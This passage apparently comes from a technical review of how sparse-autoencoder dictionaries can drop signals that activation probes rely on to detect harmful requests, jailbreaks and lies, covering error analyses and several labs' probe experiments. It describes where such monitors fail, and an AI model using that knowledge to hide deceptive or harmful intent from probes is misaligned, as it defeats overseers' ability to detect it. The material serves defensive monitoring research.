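A dictionary might omit a concept because its training went badly or because omitting it is the best solution to the training problem. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions for the second case. The analysis concerns an older type of dictionary that penalises the sum of the feature strengths. Training minimises the average of

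‖h − ĥ‖² + 2λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

where no strength can be negative, every feature direction has length 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Dorrell assumes that the codes are the best possible ones, which a real encoder may fail to find.

Suppose the error contains a concept with direction u. Let s be its strength on each token, measured from its average, and let σ² be the variance of s. For a given feature, let cos θ be the cosine of the angle between its direction and u, and look only at the tokens where that feature is off. If s ranges from s_min to s_max on those tokens, the concept can stay in the error only if

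λ·s_min ≤ −σ² cos θ ≤ λ·s_max

This condition must hold for every feature. If an existing feature starts to represent some of the concept, the reconstruction improves in proportion to σ² cos θ. But strengths cannot go below zero, so on tokens where the feature is off, it cannot represent below-average values of s. Representing them would require raising the feature's strength on every token, which increases the penalty. When the increase in the penalty exceeds the improvement in reconstruction, the best solution leaves the concept in the error.

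For example, if a concept appears on 1% of tokens with strength 5, its variance is about 0.25, and s is −0.05 when the concept is absent and 4.95 when it is present. With a penalty of λ = 2.3, and if both cases occur while each feature is off, the condition holds whenever cos θ is below about 0.46 for every feature. Random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02, so a rare concept unrelated to the existing features would easily satisfy the condition.

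Dorrell shows that no additional feature can reduce the loss if the error's length is at most λ on every token. The concept in the illustration has strength 5, well above 2.3, so training could reduce the loss by assigning it an unused feature. A concept of strength 2, with no other error on the same tokens, would stay in the error regardless of how many features were available. Enlarging a dictionary can therefore recover strong concepts that previously had no feature, but recovering weak ones may also require a smaller penalty.

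Concepts that occur only inside a broader concept are an exception. Dorrell's example is "labrador", which is never present when "dog" is absent. While the "dog" feature is off, the strength of "labrador" never varies, so s_min equals s_max and the condition fails except by coincidence. An optimal dictionary with a "dog" feature must then include some of the "labrador" direction in that feature. Likewise, if a model represented "phishing" only when it also represented "email", an optimal dictionary with an "email" feature could not leave "phishing" entirely in the error. This gives a monitor only limited protection, because one feature's strength cannot separately measure how much of each concept is present.

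Dorrell checked the condition on published dictionaries for GPT-2 Small's residual stream, which were trained on web text with this type of penalty. Dorrell paired every sufficiently active feature with each of the 50 largest directions in the error, and computed the smallest penalty at which the condition would hold for each pair. Dorrell then divided the largest of these values by the penalty used in training. If the ratio is above 1, the error contains something that an optimal dictionary would have absorbed into an existing feature.

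| Test text | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Web text; English, German and French Wikipedia | 0.19–0.35 |
| The Pile, a mixed collection | 0.45–0.81 |
| Computer code | 1.0–1.9 |

On web text, the errors satisfied the condition comfortably and would still have done so with a penalty about a third as large. On code, they violated it slightly for the main dictionary, which had 24,576 features, and clearly for one with 768. All the violations involved a direction running from indentation spaces to fragments of variable names. A dictionary trained on code would probably have represented this structure better. A monitor could have the same problem if its dictionary was trained on few examples of the misuse it is meant to catch.

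The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a concept that satisfies them could still end up in the code. The conditions also do not directly apply to TopK or JumpReLU. The GPT-2 test covered the largest directions in the error, but a safety signal might lie in a much smaller one.

### Autoencoders that preserve distances

One possible remedy is to penalise an autoencoder during training when it brings different inputs too close together. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder with Injectivity Guarantee*, start from a separation criterion with two parameters, δ and ε. Every pair of inputs at least δ apart must satisfy

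(distance between codes)/(distance between inputs) > ε

They measure the distance between inputs along the surface on which the data lie, and approximate it using shortest paths through a network of neighbouring points. They prove that a continuous encoder on a compact set of data is injective exactly when, for every positive δ, some positive ε satisfies the criterion.

The training penalty for a pair that violates the criterion is log(ε × input distance / code distance). With ε = 0.3, inputs 10 apart need codes more than 3 apart. If their codes are only 1 apart, the penalty is log(3), or about 1.1. An encoder could avoid this penalty by multiplying every code by a large number, so a second term discourages codes from being further apart than their inputs. A third term also limits distortion between nearby points by keeping the decoder's local stretching between 1/κ and κ for a chosen constant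 κ.

Zhan and colleagues compared the method with nine other autoencoders on four datasets. One was the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, which the autoencoders had to flatten into two. On average, the method preserved 96% of each point's nearest neighbours, compared with 90% for the next best method and 52% for an ordinary autoencoder. With only the limit on stretching, the autoencoder failed to unroll the sheet, and with only the separation penalty, it unrolled the sheet unevenly.

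The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. On images of a handwritten 3 at unevenly sampled angles, another method preserved more neighbours, 91% against 87%, and had a lower reconstruction error. The experiment closest to monitoring used gene-activity data from 9,891 brain cells. Zhan and colleagues trained a standard classifier on the codes to identify each cell's type:

| Numbers per code | Bi-Lipschitz autoencoder | Ordinary autoencoder |
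|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| 32 | 96.3% | 95.6% |

With 32 numbers per code, most of the benefit had disappeared. Preserving distances apparently helps a classifier most when the code is very small.

The remaining datasets were also images and simple shapes, and there seems to be no published test on language-model activations. One obstacle to such a test is that the method needs the distances between all pairs of training points. For a million activations, that is a trillion numbers, or about 4 terabytes at 4 bytes each, though Zhan and colleagues suggest approximating them from a subset. Another obstacle is that their codes are short and dense, whereas a dictionary's are long and sparse. In a region where the same k features are active, a sparse code can vary in only k independent ways. If the activations in that region vary in more than k independent ways, some of them must share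 a code, whatever penalty the training uses.

Researchers have tried other redesigns on language-model activations, but with different aims. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an autoencoder that adds noise to its code during training and learns to suppress the entries that contain only noise. The paper reports sparser codes with no increase in reconstruction error. This makes the compression more efficient but does not guarantee a minimum distance between codes.

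Compression only has to preserve the distances that matter for a monitor's labels. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) pursues this narrower goal by training dictionaries to preserve what simple predictors can read from the activations. In its controlled tests, some weak features lie in a subspace that the researchers chose beforehand to protect. Its main language-model experiment uses GPT-2 Small and a dictionary of 16,384 features with a target of 32 active.

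The guarantee covers predictors fitted separately to the original activations and to the reconstructions. It does not cover the model's own later layers, whose weights stay fixed, or ensure that a labelled concept ends up in a few features. To benefit, an operator would therefore have to retrain a probe on the reconstructions if it was trained on the original activations. The guarantee would not apply to a monitor that watches a single "deception" feature.

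## Measurements of what dictionaries leave out

Whether a dictionary drops a monitor's signal depends on what its reconstruction error contains, but researchers began by measuring how large the error is. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained dictionaries of many sizes and fitted a curve to their errors. As Engels and colleagues recount, the best fit was a power law in the number of features, n, plus a constant:

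mean squared error = A/n^α + C

The first term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows, but C does not. Suppose C is 12% of the variance, and the first term is also 12% at 16,000 features and halves each time the dictionary quadruples in size. The FVU is then 24% at 16,000 features, 18% at 64,000, 15% at 256,000 and 13.5% at about a million, so making the dictionary 64 times larger removes less than half of the error.

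Gao and colleagues suspected that the constant reflects dense structure in the activations, such as Gaussian noise, that no short list of features can describe. If the constant reflects only noise, a monitor loses nothing when the dictionary leaves that noise out. But fitting a curve to the total error cannot establish what the remaining error consists of.

### Open dictionaries in 2025 and 2026

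*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes JumpReLU dictionaries for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries of 16,000 and 256,000 features, and the residual-stream dictionaries at four depths have up to a million. The download page for one of the models, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, generally recommends dictionaries of 64,000 or 256,000 features with 30 to 60 active per token.

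*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested how well such open dictionaries reconstruct content, meaning all the variance outside the dominant direction. The table gives the median ratio of content FVU to total FVU. A ratio of 1 means that total FVU is a fair measure of how well the content is reconstructed.

| Open dictionaries | Content FVU ÷ total FVU |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024), Llama Scope, OpenAI's for GPT-2 | 1.02–1.05 |
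| Pythia | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen Scope (2026), all tokens | 98.8 |
| Qwen Scope, without the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths | about 1.03 |

At the median ratio, a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary with a total FVU of 10% would leave 21% of the content unexplained. These ratios depend heavily on the choice of tokens and units. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the ratio is 1.03 with each activation normalised first, as in training, and 10.9 without normalisation.

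The distortion comes from a few tokens whose activations have extremely large values in a few entries. These "massive activations" attract attention from other tokens and line up along one direction, which dominates the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, they occur mainly at the first token, and excluding it cuts that direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share is still 99.7% without the first token.

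The more serious problem for a monitor is that a code probe has very little content to read on those tokens. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of a standard dictionary's 64 active features were at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction, which leaves room for about one other feature. An operator can avoid this by checking activation lengths before choosing which tokens to read.

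The errors are substantial even without the distortion. The same researchers' own dictionaries left 12–33% of the content variance unexplained with 64 features active. These dictionaries were small, with four times as many features as there are numbers in the activation, so larger ones might do better.

The researchers also trained dictionaries with the dominant direction removed, then added it back to the reconstruction. Content error fell by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in every other model. They then trained probes on 20 selected features to classify sentiment, emotion and news topics. Averaged over four tasks, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model, including Qwen, where error had fallen most. However, sentiment and topic are easy to detect, and probes for a weaker signal might have benefited more.

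### How much of the error a linear map can predict

Engels and colleagues studied the error's structure in a 2025 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They used 329 open dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and discarded the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

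One regression predicted the squared length of the error from the raw activation:

‖e‖² ≈ a·h + constant

It explained 70–95% of the variance in squared error length in most cases, though less in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the activation's length, the number of active features and the model's loss, did significantly worse. Token identity did better only in the first few layers.

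A small example shows why a weighted sum can predict a squared length. Suppose a dictionary lacks two perpendicular features, which always have strengths 3 and 5 when present. The squared error is 9 when only the first is present, 25 when only the second is, and 34 when both are. If a is 3 times the first direction plus 5 times the second, then a·h equals 9, 25 and 34 in these three cases. The high scores would therefore be expected if the errors consist largely of features that the dictionary has not learned.

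An operator who runs the dictionary can compute the error's length directly instead of predicting it. The length could help flag tokens where the code is unreliable, but the operator cannot tell from it whether the missing part mattered. In the toy case, the lie and the honest answer had errors of equal length.

A harder regression predicted the whole error vector:

e ≈ Bh + constant

Here B is a square matrix. The share of variance explained ranged from 15% to 72%, and was lower for larger dictionaries and for those with more active features. B captured more than the shrinkage of reconstructions, which in Gemma Scope are about 10% shorter than the original activations. If B were only correcting for shrinkage, its prediction would point in the same direction as h, but the cosine between them was about 0.5.

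Predicting a dictionary's error requires h, which a code monitor does not read, so a predictable error is not necessarily recoverable from the code. A linear map from h predicts the toy dictionary's error perfectly, but the toy code contains no information about it. High linear predictability suggests that the dictionary is dropping whole directions. A code probe could miss a signal in those directions, while a linear probe on the raw activations could still read it.

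#### Linear and nonlinear error

The regression splits the error into a linear part, Bh, and a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew with the number of active features held fixed. In other layers it fell slightly. The linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, although Engels and colleagues extrapolate that some of it would remain even in very large ones.

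New dictionaries trained separately on the two parts of the error left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part. Features from the linear part were also about 5 percentage points easier to interpret, as judged by whether a language model could predict from a short description when each would fire. Both differences are modest, but the nonlinear part did worse on both measures, and its length was also harder to predict from h.

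They propose that the error has three sources: some features have no entry in the dictionary, some of the activation is dense and hard to describe sparsely, and the dictionary distorts the features it does represent. They suggest that the linear part of the error contains mostly missing features and dense structure, while the nonlinear part is mostly distortion. To test whether splitting the error this way can separate its sources, they used reconstructions, whose features they knew, as artificial activations and added controlled amounts of noise. Their estimate of dense structure had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added before the dictionary, and their estimate of distortion had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added after it. The method did not work as expected on a sum of random vectors, so the explanation depends on real activations resembling reconstructions.

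If it is right, a larger dictionary would recover some of the missing concepts but not reduce the distortion. Distortion is usually the milder problem for a monitor, because it adds noise to a signal that is still in the code.

Better encoding reduced the error only a little. Engels and colleagues kept the learned feature directions and used gradient pursuit, a slower search, to find a better code for each activation. This lowered the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. They could also predict up to about 10% of the total error from dictionaries for the attention and MLP modules that feed into the layer. An operator could run those dictionaries too, but most of the error would remain.

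#### Larger dictionaries fail on the same tokens

Engels and colleagues also tested whether a smaller dictionary's errors predict a larger one's, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each token, they multiplied the squared length of the smaller dictionary's error by the same fixed number to predict the larger dictionary's error. The predictions were accurate, though less so when the sizes were further apart. Larger and smaller dictionaries mostly reconstruct the same contexts poorly.

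This weakens the case for running several dictionaries as a safeguard, since they will tend to fail on the same tokens. A larger dictionary could still help, because the comparison covers only the length of the error. The larger dictionary could recover a monitor's signal on a difficult token even if its error there is still large.

### Why next-token loss is a poor guide

Researchers often judge a dictionary by inserting its reconstruction into the model and measuring how well the model still predicts text. The usual score is

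loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_reconstructed)/(L_ablated − L_original)

where L is the average next-token loss and "ablated" means that the activation has been wiped out. Wiping out an activation does such damage that high scores are easy to reach. If the original loss is 2, the ablated loss is 12 and the loss with reconstructions is 3, the score is 90%, even though the loss has risen by half.

The loss-recovered score can also stay almost unchanged while properties that matter to a monitor shift. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for one set of Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, increasing the training data from 5 million to 500 million examples raised the loss recovered only from 99.5% to 99.7%. The accuracy of a probe on the single best feature rose from 77.5% to 80.7%, but the rate of feature absorption more than doubled, from 9.8% to 21.2%. The extra data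 therefore had both a benefit and a drawback for a monitor that picks one feature.

Good scores also don't imply that training has found a stable set of features. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes training runs in which the reconstruction error seemed to have settled while feature directions from different random seeds still had little in common. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that dictionaries whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. In GPT-2, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that 47 of the 50 features with the largest effect on the loss had no match in a second training run. An operator who watches a labelled feature may therefore have to find a new one whenever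 the dictionary changes, while an operator with a code probe would only need to retrain the probe.

#### Prediction and separation use different directions

Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, studied how much noise one can add to stored activations before they become useless or stop revealing the prompt. The mathematics applies to any small change in an activation, including a small reconstruction error. The effect on the model's predictions is approximately

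KL ≈ ½ eᵀFe

The KL divergence measures how much the next-token probabilities change. F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive those probabilities are to a small change in each direction. The distances between prompts depend on a different matrix, the covariance of the directions in which their activations differ.

Suppose F assigns a sensitivity of 100 to one direction and 0.01 to another. An error of 0.1 along the first adds 0.5 nats of KL divergence (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while an error of 1 along the second adds 0.005. If lies and honest answers differ along the second direction, the larger error could make them indistinguishable while adding a hundredth as much KL divergence as the smaller one. This could plausibly happen when a model will lie later in its answer but the next word is the same either way.

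In a more extreme example, Bell estimated the 128 directions in a middle layer of Mistral-7B to which the loss was most sensitive and deleted them from the activations. The next-token probabilities changed by only 0.06 nats, whereas keeping those directions and deleting the rest changed them by several nats. A probe whose signal lay entirely within those 128 directions would have failed completely after their deletion, even though the model's predictions barely changed. The pattern reversed in GPT-2 models, and Bell's estimate of the 128 directions was unstable for the larger models. The example still holds because it requires only that some set of directions can be deleted with little effect on the model's predictions, and the Mistral-7B experiment found such a set.

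These directions were not especially useful for telling prompts apart either. Across ten models, they preserved about √(128/d) of the distance between neighbouring prompts, where d is the number of entries in an activation. Random directions would preserve about the same share.

Training a dictionary to preserve predictions could make this mismatch worse. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned some Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries on a mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested an earlier version of this approach in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* and noted that the resulting dictionaries generally have high reconstruction error but low KL divergence. Such dictionaries preserve what the model uses to predict text, which may not include what a probe needs.

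#### A certificate for average loss

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turned the insertion test into a mathematical guarantee. They first run the dictionary on calibration text and collect every feature that becomes active. They then show that the original model's expected loss is at most the sum of three terms, plus corrections for having a limited test sample:

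R(M) ≤ R(proxy) + ε + Δη

- R(proxy) is the loss when the model runs on reconstructions that use only the collected features.
- ε is the average absolute change in loss when the dictionary's full reconstruction replaces the activation.
- η is the probability that a new input needs a feature outside the collection, and Δ is the largest possible change in loss.

The bound is informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing every token with equal probability, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. The model's actual loss in their tests was 5.29 bits. They obtained these results in three of the layers, before the sampling corrections:

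| Term, in bits | Layer 4 | Layer 16 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with collected features | 15.71 | 10.72 | 6.21 |
| Average change in loss | 10.42 | 5.45 | 0.92 |
| Allowance for unseen features | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Bound | 26.29 | 17.05 | 7.17 |

Only the bound for layer 30 is informative. At that layer, the model's top prediction was the same with and without the dictionary 67% of the time, compared with 18% at layer 16 and 0.8% at layer 4. The early-layer results may make the dictionaries look worse than they are, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal applied the same TopK rule to every dictionary, including any trained with a different rule.

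A rare concept can be lost completely even when the certificate is informative. If a concept occurs on one token in 100,000 and dropping it raises the loss by 10 bits each time, the average loss rises by only 0.0001 bits. The allowance for unseen features does not help if the dictionary never learned the concept, because the concept then has no feature that could be missing from the collection.

A bad certificate may also be no reason to worry. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measured how the effect of an error grows as it passes through later layers. In Llama-3-8B, errors at layers 4 and 8 grew severely within one or two layers, while errors from layer 24 onwards grew little. A probe at layer 8 reads the code before any of this growth, so part of the damage measured by the loss score never reaches the probe. However, the early-layer errors were also larger from the start, so amplification explains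 only part of the gap between early and late layers. In GPT-2 Small, the layer made much less difference.

### Are the errors worse than random noise?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that reconstruction errors in GPT-2 Small seemed "pathological". Replacing residual stream activations with their reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence, as random errors of the same length did. The gap appeared in every layer, which suggested that dictionaries were systematically losing something the model relied on.

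Researchers then disputed what counts as random. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Most of a random vector's length therefore lies in directions the model may hardly use. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel tried a more realistic comparison, moving each activation towards an artificial one drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Lee and Heimersheim later found that this comparison was flawed because moving towards another activation also subtracts part of the original, which has a large effect on its own.

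Lee and Heimersheim instead took the difference between two artificial activations, scaled it to the required length, and added it to the original. They also tried this with two real activations. On about 2 million tokens, the average effect of each kind of noise was much closer to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6, the effects were nearly the same for dictionaries with different numbers of active features.

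Engels and colleagues say these replies show that the effect disappears, which is slightly too strong. Lee and Heimersheim found considerable variation between layers, and they warn that averages can hide differences between individual cases. The evidence shows that the typical error is about as harmful as a realistic change of the same size, but not that errors are harmless or that the worst ones resemble noise.

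Errors that vary in the same proportions as the activations are a more realistic baseline than errors in fully random directions, and they would harm a monitor more. In the earlier illustration, activations have a total variance of 100 in 3,584 dimensions, and lies and honest answers differ by 2 along the probe direction. With an FVU of 10%, the errors would have a standard deviation along the probe of about 0.05 if their directions were fully random, and about 0.35 if they varied as the activations do. If the larger errors acted as independent noise, they would lower the AUROC from 0.998 to 0.990. That drop is small, but it would be larger for a weaker signal.

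Later experiments tested how the errors affect the model. Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Each restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so even the nonlinear part affects the computation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations out of dictionary features. Real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes have almost no effect on the output. The artificial ones lacked these plateaus, even when the researchers matched statistical and geometric properties of the codes of real activations. Combining features apparently leaves out some structure that the model responds to, though nobody has shown that this structure helps to detect lies or misuse.

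### Rare concepts

Average scores are least informative about rare concepts, and many kinds of misuse are rare in ordinary text. Suppose activations have a typical length of 100 and a concept has strength 20 on one token in 100,000. Dropping the concept removes 4% of the squared length on those tokens, enough to affect a probe. But it raises the overall FVU by only 0.00004 percentage points, so learning a feature for it would barely reduce the training loss. Engels and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, which found that a concept's frequency in the data predicted whether a dictionary learned it.

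The raw activations may also represent rare concepts less cleanly. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared how different models represent the same English words. The models agreed less about rarer words, a pattern consistent with noise inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency. If the same holds for rare concepts such as nerve agents, even a probe on raw activations would have a weaker signal, and a better dictionary could not restore it.

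*Decoding Dark Matter* proposes specialised dictionaries for rare concepts. The recipe begins with a chosen subject area. A dense retrieval system, which represents texts as vectors and searches for similar ones, collects relevant training text. This makes the rare concepts less rare in the data. Training then minimises a "tilted" average of the losses instead of the ordinary one:

(1/t) · log(average of exp(t · loss))

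When t is positive, examples with large errors receive extra weight. Suppose 99 tokens have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5. The difficult token has 1% of the influence on each training step in an ordinary average, but about 36% with t = 1. Training therefore pushes the dictionary much harder to learn whatever makes that token difficult. But errors caused by noise or garbled text also receive more weight.

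The specialised dictionaries captured more of the rare concepts in their subject area than general-purpose ones did. The tilted loss also produced more interpretable features, as judged by language models that wrote and tested explanations of them. These evaluations covered the model's predictions, the number of active features and interpretability. The results are encouraging for anyone looking for a feature for a particular kind of misuse, but the evaluations did not measure how many harmful requests a monitor would catch.

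The approach suits misuse better than deception. An operator worried about phishing or nerve agents can search for text on those subjects, but a lie can be about anything, so there is no obvious subject to search for. One alternative is to train on the kind of text in which the behaviour would occur. McDougall and colleagues did something similar for the chat versions of Gemma 3, fine-tuning their dictionaries on real user prompts and the models' own replies. That brings the training data closer to what a deployed monitor reads, but unless the replies include enough lies, the dictionary is still unlikely to represent them.

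## Experiments on detecting misuse from raw and compressed activations

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of probes that detect harmful requests from raw activations and from dictionary features. The probes on raw activations worked better, which the team gave as one reason for making sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have reported detectors that worked better on dictionary features. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which tokens each detector could read.

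### Harmful requests behind unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, whether or not the model would comply. They therefore labelled a harmful request "harmful" even if it contained a successful jailbreak, which is text designed to get round a model's safety training. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and read activations at layer 20, where probes worked most reliably.

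The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a standard set of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. They also embedded some prompts in a harmless task, such as counting the words in the text, so that a probe could not succeed just by spotting alarming vocabulary. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test used prompts from other sources, along with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that did not appear in training:

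| | Training | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |
| Jailbreaks | "AIM", a role play, a "cocky genius" character, a machine-generated suffix | "Evil confidant", a prompt by the jailbreaker Pliny |
| Harmless tasks | Count the words; ignore one instruction | Repeat in capitals; find synonyms |

A linear probe on raw activations scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the OOD test. No single dictionary feature matched it, even on the training data. Smith and colleagues also tried k-sparse probes, which read only k chosen features (not the same k as in TopK). With k between about 5 and 20, these probes came close to the raw probe on familiar kinds of prompts but did clearly worse on the OOD test. The researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

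They also trained linear probes on the reconstruction ĥ. The table shows how far these probes fell below the raw probe, with the original Gemma Scope dictionary and with one the team fine-tuned on chat data.

| Dictionary | Loss on training data | Loss on familiar test data | Loss on OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

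Smith and colleagues call the reconstruction probes "significantly worse" in their introduction and "slightly worse" in their discussion. Both descriptions are defensible. If the losses are in AUROC, like the other scores, the original dictionary's OOD score was about 0.951, which is still high. But at that score, a random harmful prompt would score below a random harmless one about 49 times in 1,000, compared with about once in 1,000 for the raw probe. That difference could matter a lot to an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms.

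The raw probe was also almost perfect on this task, so the dictionaries could hardly have improved on it. Its performance may have depended partly on a dictionary. While inspecting dictionary features, the researchers noticed that a feature responding to question marks was among the best at separating the two training sets, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. Without that cleaning, the raw probe might have learned the same accidental pattern and done worse on the OOD test.

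### Lost information or the wrong features

A k-sparse probe can fail even when the code has lost no information. Suppose harmful intent is spread across 100 features, each of which separates harmful from harmless prompts by only 0.4 standard deviations, with independent, normally distributed noise. A probe on all 100 would have an AUROC of 0.998. The best probe on 20 of them would reach 0.90, and a probe on one would reach only 0.61. The k-sparse results therefore depend on what the dictionary discards, how it divides up the concept, and which features the researchers select.

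A reconstruction probe does not have this problem, because it can draw on every active feature. Its lower score is therefore better, though not conclusive, evidence that the dictionary dropped something useful. On familiar prompts, the loss was only 0.0018, so the reconstruction evidently kept nearly all of the signal. On the OOD prompts, the dictionary may have dropped the signal, or the probe may have learned to rely on patterns that did not carry over. A probe trained on reconstructions of the OOD prompts would help distinguish these explanations. If it scored 0.999 on further prompts of the same kind, the signal must have survived the compression.

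The effects of fine-tuning also suggest that there were two problems. Gemma Scope's dictionaries for the chat model were trained on ordinary web text formatted as user prompts, with no replies from the model. Smith and colleagues suspected that this made the dictionaries miss features specific to conversation. They tried training new dictionaries entirely on chat data, fine-tuning the existing ones, resetting some features to make room for new ones, and adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data. All the versions that included the model's replies performed about equally well.

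Fine-tuning reportedly closed about half of the gap between dictionary probes and the raw probe, but it reduced the reconstruction probe's OOD loss by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. Fine-tuning may therefore have helped mainly by concentrating the concept in fewer features and only slightly by preserving more information. The experiments were noisy enough that the smaller improvement could be partly due to chance.

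#### Would a perfect dictionary win?

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that sparse probes are a poor test of dictionaries. Even if a dictionary split activations into concepts that people understand, with nothing missing, a probe on a few of those concepts might not generalise better than a probe on the raw activations. Marks thinks the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Marks would consider it a fairer test to have people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones the probe may use.

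Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that a close second would have been acceptable. Nanda took a substantial gap as a sign that the dictionary had not captured the right concepts, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the dictionary was poor.

Marks's objection is persuasive for the k-sparse probes but does not explain the reconstruction result. If the dictionary were missing nothing, ĥ would equal h, and the reconstruction probe would be the same as the raw probe. The loss of 0.048 must therefore come from imperfect reconstruction, even if part of it reflects what the probe learned from the imperfect data.

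### Why pooling can make compressed activations look better

The DeepMind probes could do well by reading only the token that marks the end of the user's turn. Results were similar when the probes used each feature's maximum over the whole prompt. The researchers suggest that the model had already gathered the evidence of harmful intent at that end-of-turn token. When the evidence is spread through a long passage, a probe on the last token may miss much of it, and a dictionary is a convenient way to collect it.

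*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024) describes an early experiment at Anthropic with classifiers that separated harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. The experiment used activations from the middle layer of an 18-layer model and of Claude 3 Sonnet. The Sonnet dictionary had a million features, and its training data contained extra text about biology. The researchers trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts, then tested them on several other synthetic sets and one written by people.

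With max-pooling, which keeps each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, the dictionary classifiers matched or slightly outperformed the raw-activation classifiers on synthetic prompts, but did slightly worse on human-written ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that pooling may have led the classifier to overfit the synthetic data, because pooling gives it about 100 times as many active features per prompt. They ask readers to treat all these results as preliminary.

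They also tried adding the reconstruction error back by training a classifier on the error alone and giving its predicted probability to the feature classifier as an extra input. Where features had done worse than raw activations, this eliminated the difference. But the error alone did about as well as either the features or the raw activations, so much of its signal may have duplicated what the features already captured.

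Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, report a larger comparison at OpenAI. They used a version of GPT-4o and a dictionary with 512,000 features, of which about 64 were active per token. They trained it on 136 billion tokens of general text and then 7.7 billion tokens of conversation, with no data chosen for the monitoring tasks. Their tests covered:

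- harassment and violence, using 2,610 passages labelled by experts
- false answers to factual questions, using about 10,000 question–answer pairs
- positive and negative film reviews, about 10,000 in all.

Probes on max-pooled features generally did better than probes on the last token's raw activations. The main exception was film reviews, where the pooled probes did worse when there was little training data. A feature probe that read only the last token did better there than the pooled one, which suggests that the earlier tokens had mostly added noise.

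Max-pooling the raw activations did not help because taking the maximum of each number separately can lose how the numbers relate within a token. Suppose each token's activation has two numbers, and a first number much higher than the second indicates harm. A harmful passage has activations (2, −2) and (3, 3), and a harmless one has (0, 0) and (3, 3). Max-pooling gives (3, 3) for both passages. A feature that measures the first number minus the second has a maximum of 4 in the harmful passage and 0 in the harmless one. Pooling therefore works much better when each number already represents a meaningful feature.

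The full sequence of raw activations contains all the information in the pooled features. The pooled features did better because the raw probe read only one token, or read all the tokens in a form that pooling had scrambled. Tillman and Mossing also tested a "prompted" probe, and its results support this explanation. They added a question after each passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a raw probe on the last token of the combined text. This probe needed the least training data, and with plenty of data it did about as well as the pooled features. Combining the two methods helped little more. The question probably makes the model collect the relevant information at the last token, much as pooling does. But the operator has to run the model on the extra text, so Tillman and Mossing recommend dictionary probes when computing power is limited during monitoring.

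A further test used the encoder's output before the sparsifying step set most of it to zero. After max-pooling, these values worked no better than the final sparse code, so the zeros apparently did little to hurt the monitor's performance on those tasks. Pooling may have limited the damage, because it keeps only the highest value of each feature, and high values are the least likely to be set to zero. A monitor that judges a single token would not have this protection.

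#### A stronger raw baseline
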